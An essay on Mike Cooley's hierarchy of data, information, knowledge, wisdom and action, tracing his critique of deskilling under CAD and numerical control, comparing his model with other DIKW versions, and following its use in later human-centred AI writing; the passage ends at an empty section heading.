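# Mike Cooley's hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom

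## What Cooley saw happening to skilled work

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) was an Irish-born engineer and trade unionist who wrote about what computers do to skilled work. His best-known book, *Architect or Bee?*, came out in 1980. He drew up a hierarchy that rises from data through information, knowledge and wisdom to action, and used it to argue that the upper levels belong to people. The argument grew out of engineering design in Britain, in the years when designers were moving from the drawing board to the computer screen.

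Cooley was one of those designers. According to The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary*, he served an apprenticeship in the sugar factory at Tuam, County Galway, studied mechanical engineering in Bremen and joined Lucas Aerospace as a design engineer in 1962. In the 1970s he chaired the local branch of TASS, a union for technical staff, and helped lead the campaign for the Lucas Plan, in which workers threatened with layoffs proposed civilian products they could make with their existing skills and machines. The ideas ranged from a road-rail bus to portable kidney dialysis machines, according to *About Professor Michael Cooley* by SETU, the Irish university that keeps his archive. Management rejected the plan, and Lucas later dismissed him. He became director of technology at the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public body that invested in London firms to create jobs, and founding chairman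 of the journal *AI & Society*, whose first volume appeared in 1987.

### From the drawing board to the tape

Computer-aided design (CAD) replaces the drawing board with a screen and a program. The designer builds a part from points, lines and surfaces, and the computer stores the geometry and calculates from it. The result can then go to the workshop as instructions for a machine. Workshops, meanwhile, were turning to numerical control. In a film by MIT (1959), an engineer explains that holes in a paper tape stand for coded numbers. An electronic "director" turns the numbers into electrical signals, which drive the mechanisms that move the machine tool.

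Before numerical control, the machinist guiding the tool worked out the dimensions of a part and chose the cutting tool and the speed of the cut. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* points out that much of the knowledge this required, including whom to ask, came from experience. Under numerical control, a programmer in an office can make most of those choices beforehand. *Forces of Production*, Noble's (2011) history of machine-tool automation, reports that by the early 1980s a researcher at Virginia Polytechnic Institute was describing the operator as a "loader/unloader" who tended four or five machines. This is an example of deskilling, in which an employer reorganises a job so that the worker no longer uses a skill, and the skill declines.

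It did not work out that way in every shop. Noble also cites a tool company president with fifteen years' experience of numerical control. Vendors had told him that semi-skilled operators would do, but the president wrote that this had never worked in his firm and that the best results came from the best people.

The skill a machinist loses is often hard to write down. A turner at a lathe can feel that a cut is going wrong and still be unable to write a manual that would teach a beginner to feel it. Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, called this the tacit dimension, and Moore (1996), in *Human-Centred Design*, sums up his idea as "we know more than we can tell". Moore gives the example of an automatic bank payment that overdrew Moore's account just after a trip to Spain. A clerk who knew the customer might have noticed the foreign withdrawals, remembered that the university would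 pay its staff in two days, and held the payment. A programmer could write a rule for that case, but Moore claims that nobody could write rules for everything the clerk knows. Cooley added a social point, which the reviewer Orlando Hill picks out of *Architect or Bee?*, that schools and employers confuse skill with the ability to talk about it, and so assume that a student who cannot explain how he did something has failed to understand it.

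### The 1987 paper

In *Human Centred Systems*, published in the first volume of *AI & Society*, Cooley (1987) argued that work in the design office was being reorganised as work in the workshop had been. He traced the process to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", who timed each job in isolation, moved all the thinking to the managerial staff and gave the worker minute instructions. For decades this made office work more interesting, because office staff took over the planning. Cooley thought it naive to expect office work to escape the same method. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, had already written that the division of labour works as well on mental operations as on mechanical ones.

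Cooley had tested the idea in a doctoral thesis, which he finished in 1981. He hypothesized that CAD would cause designers the same kind of trouble that new machinery had caused skilled manual workers. The findings "tended to support the hypothesis", as SETU quotes the thesis, and gave "indicators" that some of the problems were beginning to appear. This result is much more modest than the tone of the 1987 paper. Hill questions Cooley's claim that workers under Taylor's methods could not develop the confidence and range of skills to play a creative part in society, since the workers of Lucas Aerospace had shown exactly those qualities when they drew up their plan.

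Cooley's central complaint in the paper is that engineers call a system "scientific" only if it is predictable, repeatable and open to mathematical measurement. Judgement (deciding a particular case by weighing things that no stated rule settles), intuition and a sense of feel all meet these criteria poorly, so a designer who accepts the criteria will see people as a disturbance and try to keep them out. Cooley thought this reasoning overlooked that people, though they make a system less predictable, also make it sturdier because they cope with events its designers failed to predict.

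Cooley then contrasted people, who are slow, inconsistent and unreliable but highly creative, with machines, which are fast, consistent and reliable but "totally non-creative". He rejected the conclusion that each should take the half of the job that suits it. Giving the routine half of a design to a computer would require dividing the design in two, and designers do not work that way. They assemble quantities, evaluate them, and go back for more, and nobody can say beforehand when they will need to use judgement. Splitting the work would do to designers what Taylor had done to manual workers when he separated hand from brain.

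The paper's only evidence for calling the machine "totally non-creative" is a reference to Cooley's own book. The description was fair enough for the CAD systems of the day. His case against splitting the work does not depend heavily on it, though, because a design would be just as hard to divide if the machine had some creativity.

The paper also makes claims about strain, which need more caution. A computer produces numbers faster than a designer can weigh them. Cooley reports that the engineering union AUEW had found cases in mechanical design where the rate of decision-making rose by approximately 1900, presumably per cent. He adds that an engineer's efficiency at a screen falls by 30–40% in the first hour and by 70–80% in the second. The efficiency figures come from a 1973 conference paper, so the experiments were at least fourteen years old and concerned the screens of the early 1970s.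 If the figures were right, engineers would have been very inefficient by the end of the second hour, and it is hard to see why employers would then have wanted the equipment in continuous use, as Cooley says they did. Concern about strain was common at the time, and in 1975 the International Labour Office recommended safeguards against nervous fatigue among white-collar workers.

### HARNESS and the bee

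Cooley thought architects believed they were safe from all this because they practised an art. His counter-example was HARNESS, a software system that treated every building as a communication route. The architect designed a building on a screen by placing pre-set architectural elements, stored in the computer, around the route. Architects could use only these elements. They chose the arrangement but had no say in the kinds of element or their form. Cooley compared the job to operating a sophisticated Lego set.

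Here Cooley drew on the comparison in Marx's *Capital* that gave his book its title. Marx wrote that a bee building its cells puts many an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining the structure before building it. Cooley said that systems like HARNESS reduce architects to "bee-like behaviour". Strictly speaking, this is too strong, because someone who arranges stock elements on a screen still pictures the building before anyone lays a brick, which is all that Marx required of the worst architect. HARNESS took away only the part of the imagining that concerned the elements themselves, which other people had already done.

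Those other people were probably civil servants. Cooley never mentions hospitals, but his description closely matches a National Health Service programme of the same name. *Modernization of our Hospital System* (Fair, 2018) reconstructs the programme's history from ministry papers. From the late 1960s, government architects planned a family of standard hospital departments that would branch off a heavily serviced corridor called the "Harness zone", named after the wiring harness of a car. A Cambridge University research centre helped develop computer programs that could generate workable layouts within days. One senior member of the team looked forward to a "standard kit of parts" that would yield an almost endless range of hospitals.

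Fair's account partly supports Cooley and partly counts against him. A small group did the inventing and left the arranging to everyone else, which is the division between planning and execution that Cooley objected to. But the software did not create that division. Ministers and officials had favoured standard designs since the early 1960s, before the computer programs existed, because a new hospital could take ten years to design and build. The scheme also did not spread across the whole profession. The regional hospital boards were reluctant to take other people's designs, the estimated cost of a Harness hospital was 7% over the approved limits, and the government gave up the full system in 1975. Only two complete Harness hospitals were built, at Dudley and Stafford. The successor, Nucleus, kept standardised planning but dropped the standard structure and cladding, and more than fifty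 Nucleus schemes had begun by 1986.

Cooley had one piece of evidence of lasting harm to architects. At a meeting of the British Computer Society, architects from a local authority said that colleagues who had spent two or three years on systems of this kind found it very hard to get normal design work, because employers regarded them as deskilled. This is hearsay, and it concerns employers' beliefs, which may not match what these architects could still do. Cooley himself called for research into whether the trouble was inherent in the way CAD came into offices or was simply misuse. Fifteen years later, Lawson (2002), in *CAD and Creativity*, asked how far CAD had enhanced creativity in architecture and found it "somewhat wanting". That counts against the promise that CAD would liberate designers, but does not show that CAD had made them worse.

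### Programming by doing

Cooley's second main example was turning, the shaping of metal on a lathe, which in the toolroom was among the most skilled jobs in engineering. To program a numerically controlled machine in the usual way, a programmer first decides how to machine the part and then describes the process in a special language. Some commands define and name points, lines and surfaces, and others move the tool in relation to them. The programmer has to put together every motion from this small vocabulary. Cooley saw this as an attempt to build into the machine the intelligence that a skilled worker would have used at the lathe.

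Analogic part programming, the subject of David Gossard's 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT, doesn't require the machinist to use a programming language. The machinist watches a display of the whole working area, including the workpiece, the fixtures that hold it, and the cutting tool and its position. The machinist turns a crank or moves a joystick to take the tool through the cut on the screen, and the system reads the movements precisely enough to machine the real part from them. The machinist still decides how to make the cut, and nobody has to put that skill into words or symbols.

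Large companies and funding bodies showed little interest in the method, which Cooley put down to "an entirely political judgement rather than a technological one". Noble's history of a similar method, record-playback, supports him. In record-playback, a machine records a person's movements and then repeats them. In February 1972 a plant supervisor at Ford named Kuhn used a method of this kind to prepare the tape for a window regulator, a car part, in ten minutes. Ford's official programming system could take days over such a job. Ford ordered Kuhn to drop his method and never adopted it. In Noble's account, managers did not want programming to move to the shop floor, where it would strengthen the union. The engineers behind the official system wanted to keep control of programming, and nobody wanted to admit that the company had spent a fortune on the wrong system.

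"Entirely" is still too strong. The US Air Force paid for much of the early development of numerical control, and it wanted wing sections and other complicated shapes. Noble himself recommends record-playback for most metalworking outside aerospace. Donald Hunt, who wrote the history of MIT's project, blamed record-playback's failure on the difficulty of coordinating more than one axis of movement. Noble replies that numerical control had similar difficulties.

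Record-playback did find a use in robots. General Motors bought the first Unimate, an early industrial robot, in 1961. A worker guided the arm through a job such as spot welding or spray-painting, and the arm then repeated the movements. In the same way, a recording that spares a machinist from learning a programming language also lets the employer make every later copy of the part without using the machinist's skill again. Cooley, who expected analogic programming to keep skilled people at work alongside the machine, passed over this difficulty.

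### Human-centred systems

Cooley called the alternative human-centred systems, meaning technology designed to use and extend the skill of the people who work with it. The Irish Times credits him with coining the term. CAD could be human-centred too. The control engineer Howard Rosenbrock had built a design program in which the computer did the heavy calculation and displayed how stable a control system would be, how fast it would respond and how sensitive it was to disturbance. The designer used the displays to judge the result and to see how a poor one might be improved. Rosenbrock warned that CAD could instead break design down into a sequence of simple choices that someone with less training could make.

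By 1987 the Greater London Enterprise Board was coordinating a project to build a whole manufacturing system along these lines, with nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million from the European Community over three years. The worker was to dominate the machine, and the designers were to treat the worker's subjective judgements as valid scientific knowledge. The paper gives the project's aims but no results, because the work had barely started.

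The Board was also developing a medical expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a patient's case. It would show the general practitioner the assumptions behind its database and present a range of treatments to doctor and patient together, so that the two had to discuss them. The rules covered only a core of established facts. Cooley placed tacit knowledge, intuition and imagination around this core, and said they "cannot or should not" be reduced to rules. He did not say whether he was relying on a claim about what a computer is able to do or one about what people ought to hand over to it. He said the designers were concentrating on knowledge and wisdom rather than on data and information, and illustrated this with a small diagram of his hierarchy.

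## The levels of the hierarchy and how it compares with others

Cooley set out the hierarchy in two sentences of *Architect or Bee?* (1987 Hogarth Press edition, p. 11, quoted in Satinder Gill's *AI & society, knowledge, culture and communication*, 2023). Data "suitably organised and acted upon may become information". Information may become knowledge when it is "absorbed, understood and applied by people". If they apply the knowledge frequently in one domain, it may become wisdom, which may become the basis for "positive action".

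Histories of the model often date Cooley's version to 1980, when *Architect or Bee?* was first published, but whether that edition contained the passage is unconfirmed. The 1980 and 1982 editions were both subtitled *The Human/Technology Relationship*. In a 2016 tribute also titled *Architect or Bee?*, Karamjit Gill describes the 1987 edition as a revised version with a new subtitle, *The Human Price of Technology*. Cooley could have added the passage then, so 1987 is the safe date.

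In the passage itself, Cooley starts with data. It is also unconfirmed whether he ever drew a version with a level of signals or noise below data, in the 1987 book or in "Human-centered design", his chapter in Jacobson's (1999) *Information design*.

### From data to action

Cooley does not define "data", which usually means recorded observations, such as the temperatures that a weather station logs each day. For data to become information, somebody or something has to organise them suitably and act on them, so figures that sit untouched in a file remain data. Cooley's phrase "acted upon" could mean that a person responds to the data or only that a machine processes them. He has not mentioned people at this point, so a computer could perhaps turn data into information.

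The next level, knowledge, is the first to involve people, who have to absorb, understand and apply the information. Philosophers don't usually require the application. In the traditional analysis, which Frické (2019) sets out in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has good reason to. She can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without ever using the fact, but in Cooley's sense that would still be information. Knowledge in his sense is closer to know-how, which includes the tacit knowledge that he valued in skilled workers.

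Wisdom, for Cooley, comes from applying knowledge again and again in one domain. This is a more modest idea of wisdom than that of the philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Frické quotes. Nozick thought a wise person had to understand the most important goals of life, what must be given up to reach them, which limits to accept and how to cope with tragedy. Cooley doesn't require any of this, so an experienced toolmaker or nurse might be wise in his sense but foolish about everything outside their work.

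The hierarchy ends in action, but Cooley doesn't explain what makes an action "positive". Satinder Gill inserts her own word, "normative", in square brackets before it, presumably to indicate that the action should follow from a view of what is right.

In a hypothetical example of how the levels connect, a sensor on a lathe measures the vibration of the cutting tool thousands of times a second, and the stored readings are data. A program sorts the readings by frequency and displays a peak that has been growing for half a minute. The data become information when the machinist responds by lowering the cutting speed. She gains knowledge when she works out that the workpiece, a long thin shaft, is bending away from the tool and springing back, and uses this to choose a better speed and support the shaft closer to the cut. After several hundred more shafts, she can tell a harmless hum from the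 start of a vibration that will spoil the surface. This is wisdom in Cooley's sense, and it lets her stop a cut when she judges that the tool is about to break, even though the readings are still below the alarm limit.

Cooley uses "may" three times in the passage, and grammatically it applies to action as well. Every step in the workshop could fail. If the sensor has come loose, organising the readings will not make them useful. The machinist might slow the lathe whenever a light comes on, without understanding why. She might spend years on one easy part and never meet a case that teaches her anything. Or the firm might forbid operators to stop a cut, and then her wisdom would not lead to action.

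The "may" also connects the hierarchy to Cooley's complaint about numerical control. An operator who only loads and unloads a machine rarely applies what he knows about cutting metal, so his knowledge has little chance of becoming wisdom. On this reading, deskilling wastes the skill of experienced workers and also keeps the next generation from getting the practice they need to become experienced.

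### Other versions

Several people published something similar to Cooley's hierarchy before or around the time he did. The best known are the poet T. S. Eliot, the economist Kenneth Boulding, the American diplomat Harlan Cleveland, and the management theorists Milan Zeleny and Russell Ackoff. Writers on information and management use the abbreviation DIKW for any model that ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom.

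| Version | Data | Information | Knowledge | Wisdom | Further levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot, 1934 | None | Not defined | What we lose in information | What we lose in knowledge | Life, which we lose in living |
| Boulding, 1955 | Signals, then messages | Ranked above messages | The top level | None | None |
| Cleveland, 1982 | No level of its own | Facts and ideas | Ranked above information | The top level | None |
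| Zeleny, 1987 | "Know-nothing" | The ingredients of bread | The choice of recipe | The choice of menu | Enlightenment, added in 2004 |
| Cooley, 1987 | Not defined | Data organised and acted upon | Information that people absorb, understand and apply | Knowledge applied frequently in a domain | Positive action |
| Ackoff, 1989 | Symbols for observed properties | Answers to who, what, when and how many | Know-how | Judgement of value | Understanding, just below wisdom |

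Eliot's lines come from a chorus in his pageant play *The Rock*, which asks "Where is the wisdom we have lost in knowledge?" and then "Where is the knowledge we have lost in information?" He was describing how wisdom and knowledge are lost, and had no theory of how people gain them. Cooley feared a similar loss. According to Karamjit Gill, Cooley warned that turning people's knowledge and experience into information and data also turns their judgement into calculation, which means following explicit steps on quantities or symbols. Eliot was lamenting modern life, while Cooley blamed particular ways of organising work, which people could change.

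Boulding's hierarchy started lower than Cooley's, with signals and messages. In his scheme, the voltage from the machinist's sensor would be a signal before anyone recorded it as a number. His hierarchy stopped at knowledge and did not include wisdom or action. In 1974 Nicholas Henry, who wanted the US government to manage its knowledge, distinguished raw facts from "data that changes us", as Williams (2014) recounts in *Models, Metaphors and Symbols for Information and Knowledge Systems*.

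Cleveland called his version "the T.S. Eliot hierarchy", so he didn't claim to have invented it either. According to Williams, he thought data become information when we organise or present them so that we can easily draw conclusions. Cooley's "suitably organised" is much the same idea, but Cooley adds that someone or something must also act on the data. He published his passage two years before Cleveland if it dates from 1980, or in the same year as Zeleny's paper if he wrote it for the revised edition.

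Zeleny is the closest to Cooley on who can have knowledge. In 1987 he held that data and information can be generated, but that knowledge and wisdom are human, depend on context and make no sense without human decision-making and judgement. In his example of baking bread, the ingredients are information, choosing between recipes takes knowledge, and choosing the menu takes wisdom, because the cook has to know why anyone should want bread with this meal. Williams's table gives "know-how" to information and "know-what" to knowledge, while other histories reverse these labels, which fits the bread example better. Yet the same table also pairs knowledge with decision support systems, expert systems and artificial intelligence. Zeleny may have meant that such programs help a person who has the knowledge.

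Ackoff drew the line higher up, just below wisdom. He defined knowledge as know-how, the ability to turn information into instructions and so control a system, and he did not reserve it for people. Next came understanding, which the web essay *Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom* describes as an appreciation of "why", and then wisdom, which it describes as evaluated understanding. For Ackoff, only wisdom needed judgement, because it depends on ethical and aesthetic values that are personal to whoever acts. He wrote that people would never be able to assign wisdom-generating systems to automata. Cooley's conviction that the top of the hierarchy belongs to people was therefore common among writers on the subject in the late 1980s, but they disagreed about where the human part starts.

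Ackoff and Cooley also differ on how long the upper levels last. Ackoff thought that information ages quickly, that knowledge lasts longer, that understanding has "an aura of permanence" and that wisdom becomes a permanent possession of the human race. Cooley had watched designers and machinists lose skills within a few years of a change in their jobs. He held that knowledge becomes wisdom through frequent use, which suggests that wisdom would not last if it were never used. They may differ because Ackoff was thinking of what humanity accumulates and Cooley of what an individual worker can do.

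Cooley's hierarchy is distinctive for its emphasis on practice. Each level depends on somebody doing something with the level below, and the series ends in action. In *The wisdom hierarchy*, Rowley (2007) reviewed widely read books on information systems and knowledge management. The books usually defined each level above data by the one beneath it, but their accounts of the processes that turn one level into the next varied much more, and they included little about wisdom. Cooley also defines each level by the one below, but he supplies something these later textbooks lacked by naming a process each time, although "frequently applied" explains little about how anyone becomes wise.

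Experts did not agree on the definitions either. In a survey published in the same year as Rowley's review, Chaim Zins collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 scholars, and Williams reports that Zins called the logical hierarchy a "fairy tale". Most people now meet DIKW as a pyramid, but its supposed founders, Zeleny and Ackoff, never drew one. The pyramid's shape suggests that the world holds more data than information and more knowledge than wisdom, though some writers have argued the reverse. Cooley makes no claim about amounts in his two sentences.

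### Frické's objections

Frické has argued since 2009 that information scientists should abandon DIKW. He mainly objects to Ackoff's view that we infer information from data, replying that much information could not have been inferred from data. Data record single facts, for example that rattlesnake A is dangerous and that rattlesnake B is dangerous. An ordinary database can hold any number of such facts, joined by "and", but they do not entail that all rattlesnakes are dangerous, because the next snake might be harmless. Yet the general statement is surely information. The mass of an electron, roughly 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, is also information, but electrons are not observable and Ackoff's data are products of observation.

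Frické also points out that data depend on theory. When an engineer sees a voltmeter's needle pointing to 2, the datum she records is that the voltage in the circuit is 2 volts. She relies on a theory of how the instrument works to infer the voltage from the needle's position. Ilkka Tuomi had already argued on similar grounds in 1999 for reversing the hierarchy, so that knowledge comes first and data last.

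Frické holds Ackoff to a high standard in the rattlesnake argument. Scientists routinely accept general statements on evidence that does not strictly entail them, and Ackoff could call that inference too. Frické follows Karl Popper in rejecting this kind of inference. The voltmeter argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on any view about induction.

The objections based on the snakes and the electron don't apply to Cooley, because he says that data may become information, which leaves room for information that was never data. The voltmeter objection does apply. Somebody has to know which way of organising the data is "suitable", and in the workshop somebody had to know that vibration was worth measuring and where to put the sensor. So knowledge is needed before the level where Cooley introduces it, and he mentions no way back from the upper levels to the lower ones. Karamjit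 Gill, in *From judgment to calculation* (2019), described the movement from data to action as a cycle with feedback loops, in which people can intervene at various points. That would meet the objection, but it is a different model from the one in Cooley's passage.

Frické illustrates the step from information to knowledge with riding a bicycle. A book can help with advice such as "if you want to turn left, lean left", but nobody rides by looking up rules, and a child may learn without any particular piece of information. This is awkward for Ackoff, who wants know-how that can produce instructions, because riders who cannot put their know-how into words cannot turn it into instructions.

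Cooley never requires people to write their knowledge down, so his hierarchy accommodates practical skill more easily than one that does. Frické describes a learner who starts with written rules and gradually turns them into a skill, which is very close to Cooley's account of absorbing, understanding and applying information. The child who learned without a book is harder to fit into the hierarchy. Much of what a turner knows also came from handling metal, and it is doubtful that this was ever information in the sense of organised data. Cooley himself believed in this sort of knowledge, but his hierarchy has no separate path for it.

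Frické's criticism is most damaging to Cooley's account of wisdom. Frické holds that wisdom uses data, information and know-how but belongs to another category, and that nobody can distil it from them. A wise person also needs good ends. Cooley's wisdom grows out of frequent application, which can serve any end. A card sharp who applies his knowledge in one domain every night becomes a better cheat. Cooley could reply that knowledge only *may* become wisdom and that a cheat's actions are not positive. But then the values come from the word "positive", which he leaves unexplained, and not from practice alone.

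Frické's methodological objection is that DIKW encourages managers to collect as much data as possible and wait for them to become information. He calls this mindless, and borrows Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society as evidence for science. The notes were useless because the man had no question in mind. Frické thinks managers should begin with a question and then look for the data that answer it. He adds that analysing data without background theory invites unsound statistics.

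Very little of this applies to Cooley. He does not advise collecting data, and he does not count data as information unless someone organises or acts on them. However, he does not advise starting with a question in this passage, so a manager who wanted to build a data warehouse could still fairly quote the first half in support.

Because Cooley writes "may", most of Frické's logic does not apply to him, but he can also conclude less from the passage. If the steps are one possible route among several, the examples of rattlesnakes, electrons and children on bicycles do not refute him. But then he has said only that knowledge may result when people absorb, understand and apply information. That does not rule out knowledge arising in some other way, so it does not establish that only people can turn information into knowledge. If he meant the steps strictly, so that nothing counts as knowledge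 unless people have made it out of information, the upper levels do belong to people, but Frické's counterexamples apply in full.

Cooley could apply the words "by people" strictly and everything else loosely, and he probably intended this, given how he wrote about skill. But the claim about people would then be a separate premise, and he doesn't argue for it in the passage.

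## How Cooley and later writers on human-centred AI used the idea

Cooley also argued elsewhere that judgement belongs to people, and others took up that premise from him, often without the hierarchy. The hierarchy's influence is therefore easy to overstate, because someone who shares the premise may never have used the hierarchy or even heard of it.

### From judgement to calculation

In *From judgment to calculation* (2007), Cooley repeated his complaint from twenty years earlier that engineers demanded predictability, repeatability and measurement. He listed things this demand rules out, including tacit knowledge, heuristics and dreams, which he considered "peculiarly human". Heuristics, or rules of thumb, are an odd item on the list, because programmers had been building them into computers since the 1950s.

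He also thought the shift from judgement to calculation led "in some cases" to "an abject dependency on the machine", in which the people who used its output could not disagree with it or even question it. A professional who tolerated this might be abdicating responsibility. The architects who used HARNESS had lost some control over a building. These professionals were still responsible for results but could no longer tell whether they were right.

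Cooley repeated a saying that the people who make the best use of computers in complex work already know roughly what the answer will be. Suppose an engineer expects a steel beam to sag about four millimetres, but a program calculates forty. She looks for the mistake and finds that someone entered the load in the wrong unit. A colleague who has only ever used the program has no estimate to compare, so forty millimetres may seem as reasonable to him as four. The saying is plausible, but Cooley reports it only as a saying, and the phrase "in some cases" leaves open how common the dependency is.

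The engineer's estimate comes from applying her knowledge many times in one domain, which is how Cooley's hierarchy describes wisdom. But Cooley doesn't make this connection in his abstract, or mention data, information or wisdom there. It is unconfirmed whether the full paper restates the hierarchy, so the paper can only be counted as sharing the hierarchy's conclusion.

The phrase in the title comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who subtitled his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) *From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's questions and replies. According to Karamjit Gill's 2019 editorial, he meant it to make people more aware of what computers could not do. To his surprise, psychoanalysts welcomed it as a way to shorten waiting times, since one computer could deal with several hundred patients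 an hour. *Judging Computation* recounts that he was also worried by users who believed the program was intelligent, and that he was treated as a "heretic" when he began to question the direction of AI research. He was born in Germany, and when he considered keeping quiet, he was troubled by how German academics had behaved under Hitler.

In Gill's summary of the book, Weizenbaum attacked the assumptions that computers can get beyond information and come to know what people know, and that all human knowledge can take the form of "information structures". He argued that some knowledge is bodily, that people learn some things only because other people have treated them as human beings, and that any symbolic description of reality leaves out something that matters for some human purpose. Like Cooley, Weizenbaum drew the line between information and knowledge, but he gave reasons for it, while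 Cooley gave none in his two sentences.

### The hierarchy in reverse

Karamjit Gill spent a sabbatical year with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board in 1985–86, as he recalled in his 2016 tribute. Cooley sponsored Gill's research visit to the United States and introduced him to Weizenbaum. Through Weizenbaum, Gill met Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher and one of the field's strongest believers, who called the brain a "meat machine". Weizenbaum and Minsky both supported Gill's idea for a journal, which became *AI & Society*, and both joined its founding boards. Despite Minsky's early involvement, the journal's editorials have mostly followed Weizenbaum and Cooley.

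In the tribute, Gill attributes to Cooley a warning about turning knowledge into data and judgement into calculation, a move down the hierarchy that ends with people as appendages of the machine. For example, the machinist with the long thin shaft might tell her firm how she knows when to slow the lathe. An engineer turns her knowledge into information by writing a rule: reduce the speed when the vibration peak passes a certain height. A programmer then stores that height in the controller as a number, which is data. The next operator only has to compare a reading with the number, and cannot tell the harmless hum from the dangerous vibration.

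Cooley's passage only goes upwards, so attributing the descent to him relies on Gill's report of his views. That report is consistent with Cooley's account of the design office, but Gill cites *Architect or Bee?* without quoting the hierarchy. Gill's warning also combines writing a rule with making everybody follow it, though a firm can do the first without the second. The machinist can still hear what she heard before the rule was written, and she loses her skill only if the firm then makes everybody follow it. Cooley's case against Taylor was mainly about that second step, which is a decision about how to organise work.

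In his 2019 editorial, Gill names all five of Cooley's levels in Cooley's order and lists *Architect or Bee?* among his references, but he does not credit Cooley with the sequence. He uses it to describe how doctors, engineers and craftspeople judge whether data are accurate, relevant and acceptable. He contrasts this with a model he calls "calculation to judgement", in which a computer works out the judgement from the data. He argues that judging means finding coherence among conflicting possibilities, and that nobody can reduce this to calculation. He therefore disagrees with those who expect that enough data and processing speed will let machines outdo human judgement in this way.

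He asserts the last point without demonstrating it. Massimo Negrotti, one of the journal's founding editors, was less sure. In the same issue, he suggested that intuition could be a shortcut in which the brain quickly applies learned rules in the background. He pointed out that no expert shows intuition in a subject without first learning its rules. If Negrotti is right, some of what Cooley called judgement is calculation that people do without noticing.

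Gill (2020) wrote in *Prediction paradigm* that the challenge had grown from "judgment to calculation" in the 1980s to "Human to Calculation", because companies were now trying to predict and steer behaviour and emotion as well as work. He said that Cooley, Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned of this early. He credited Cooley with a warning about the automation of skill and knowledge, so the editorial shares his conclusion but does not cite the hierarchy for it.

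One of Gill's examples is software that predicts crime, whose predictions go back into the system as new data. If a program sends more police to one district, for instance, officers will record more offences there, and those records will seem to confirm the prediction. Somebody has to check, independently of the software, whether the data really show more crime. But Gill also reports that hiring software, though it can copy the prejudices in its data, can reveal which decisions lead to a more diverse workplace. In that case, the software would expose a fault in people's judgement.

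### Wisdom as tacit knowledge

Satinder Gill, the journal's managing editor, has made the fullest use of the hierarchy, quoting the passage in two editorials from 2023. Geoff Mulgan, then head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, opened a conference in Cambridge in 2019 by asking how collective intelligence could orchestrate different kinds of tacit knowledge, and he said that the deepest kind is wisdom. Gill connects this remark with Cooley, who made wisdom "a prerequisite for positive action".

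"Prerequisite" is stronger than Cooley's wording. He wrote that wisdom may become the basis for positive action, so someone without wisdom could still act well. For example, a novice operator who stops a lathe because a light has come on may save the workpiece. Cooley doesn't mention tacit knowledge in the passage either, but a diagram in the other editorial supports the connection.

The editorial *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures* (Gill 2023) reproduces a diagram of what Cooley called the "cybernetic transformation" and refers the reader to page 12 of the 1987 book. The diagram includes the five levels along with signal and noise, which the passage on page 11 leaves out. This is good evidence that Cooley drew a version with signal and noise, though Gill (2023) writes "cf." before the page number and may have changed some details. The diagram also has an area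 marked as tacit and two pairs of labels, objective and subjective, and calculation and judgement. Presumably calculation belongs with data, and judgement with wisdom. If so, Cooley had already linked the hierarchy to Weizenbaum's contrast in 1987, and Karamjit Gill's descent from judgement to calculation is closer to the diagram than to the passage.

Satinder Gill gives a historical example of the descent from knowledge to data. In the 1980s and 1990s, she writes, AI researchers tried to extract tacit knowledge from experts and turn it into data for machines. They called tacit knowledge a "bottleneck", treating it only as an obstacle to getting the data out. She thinks they went wrong partly by assuming that each person holds such knowledge individually. In her view, it arises between people, as when musicians or dancers adjust to one another.

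Gill's example of wisdom is an elderly prima ballerina showing a step to a younger one. The younger dancer has equal technique, but the older woman's movements communicate more subtly. This fits Cooley's account of wisdom as knowledge frequently applied in a domain. Whether it fits Gill's own view is less clear, because the difference seems to lie in what the older dancer has done over a lifetime. The example illustrates what Gill means by wisdom without proving that a machine could never have it.

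### A lab for Cooley's papers

Cooley's family gave his archive of more than 1,400 items, including letters, drawings, slides and cassette tapes, to what is now SETU. Librarians, researchers and students there formed a lab to digitise it. The three principles that the INSYTE-Cooley Research Lab takes from Cooley are to value tacit knowledge, augment people's work without replacing it, and make socially useful things; they do not include the hierarchy.

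Brenda O'Neill and Larry Stapleton, who work on the project, wrote a manifesto for it, *A New Manifesto For Systems Engineering Design Praxis* (2020). Their first point is to reject the automation of human work "unless invited by the individual performing the task". This is more practical than anything in the hierarchy because it specifies who decides whether to automate a task. They also promise to safeguard the "embedded wisdom" of the objects in their care. The phrase is close to Cooley's vocabulary, but he located wisdom in people who practise something, and an archive can hold only what such people left behind. Another point favours "a repeatable process", which is surprising because they admire Cooley, who objected to the demand for repeatability. They may only mean that other libraries should be able to follow the same steps.

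Cooley would have recognised a difficulty in this work: MARC, the cataloguing format most libraries use, suits books but describes a sculpture or a box of slides poorly. O'Neill and Stapleton (2022), in *Digital cultural heritage standards*, prefer METS, a Library of Congress standard that lets cataloguers use different schemes for different kinds of object. METS takes more work because each description also needs a profile, and a 2012 survey in Ireland found that only 6% of institutions used it.

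A richer format still turns knowledge into data. A librarian who knows why a tape mattered has to put that into fields, and whatever she cannot put into words stays out of the catalogue. O'Neill and Stapleton respond by keeping her in charge. Their model of digital curation puts a person at the centre, where a widely known model puts data. Librarians and software developers are supposed to learn from each other and change both the software and the procedure as they go. This is a sensible way to avoid losing knowledge, but the 2022 paper is a survey of standards and does not measure how much tacit knowledge the method preserves. In 2020 the lab was still testing the method, which it calls ENRICHER. *AI & Society* published a further study of the lab in 2025, but whether it draws on the hierarchy is unconfirmed.

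### Beyond the journal

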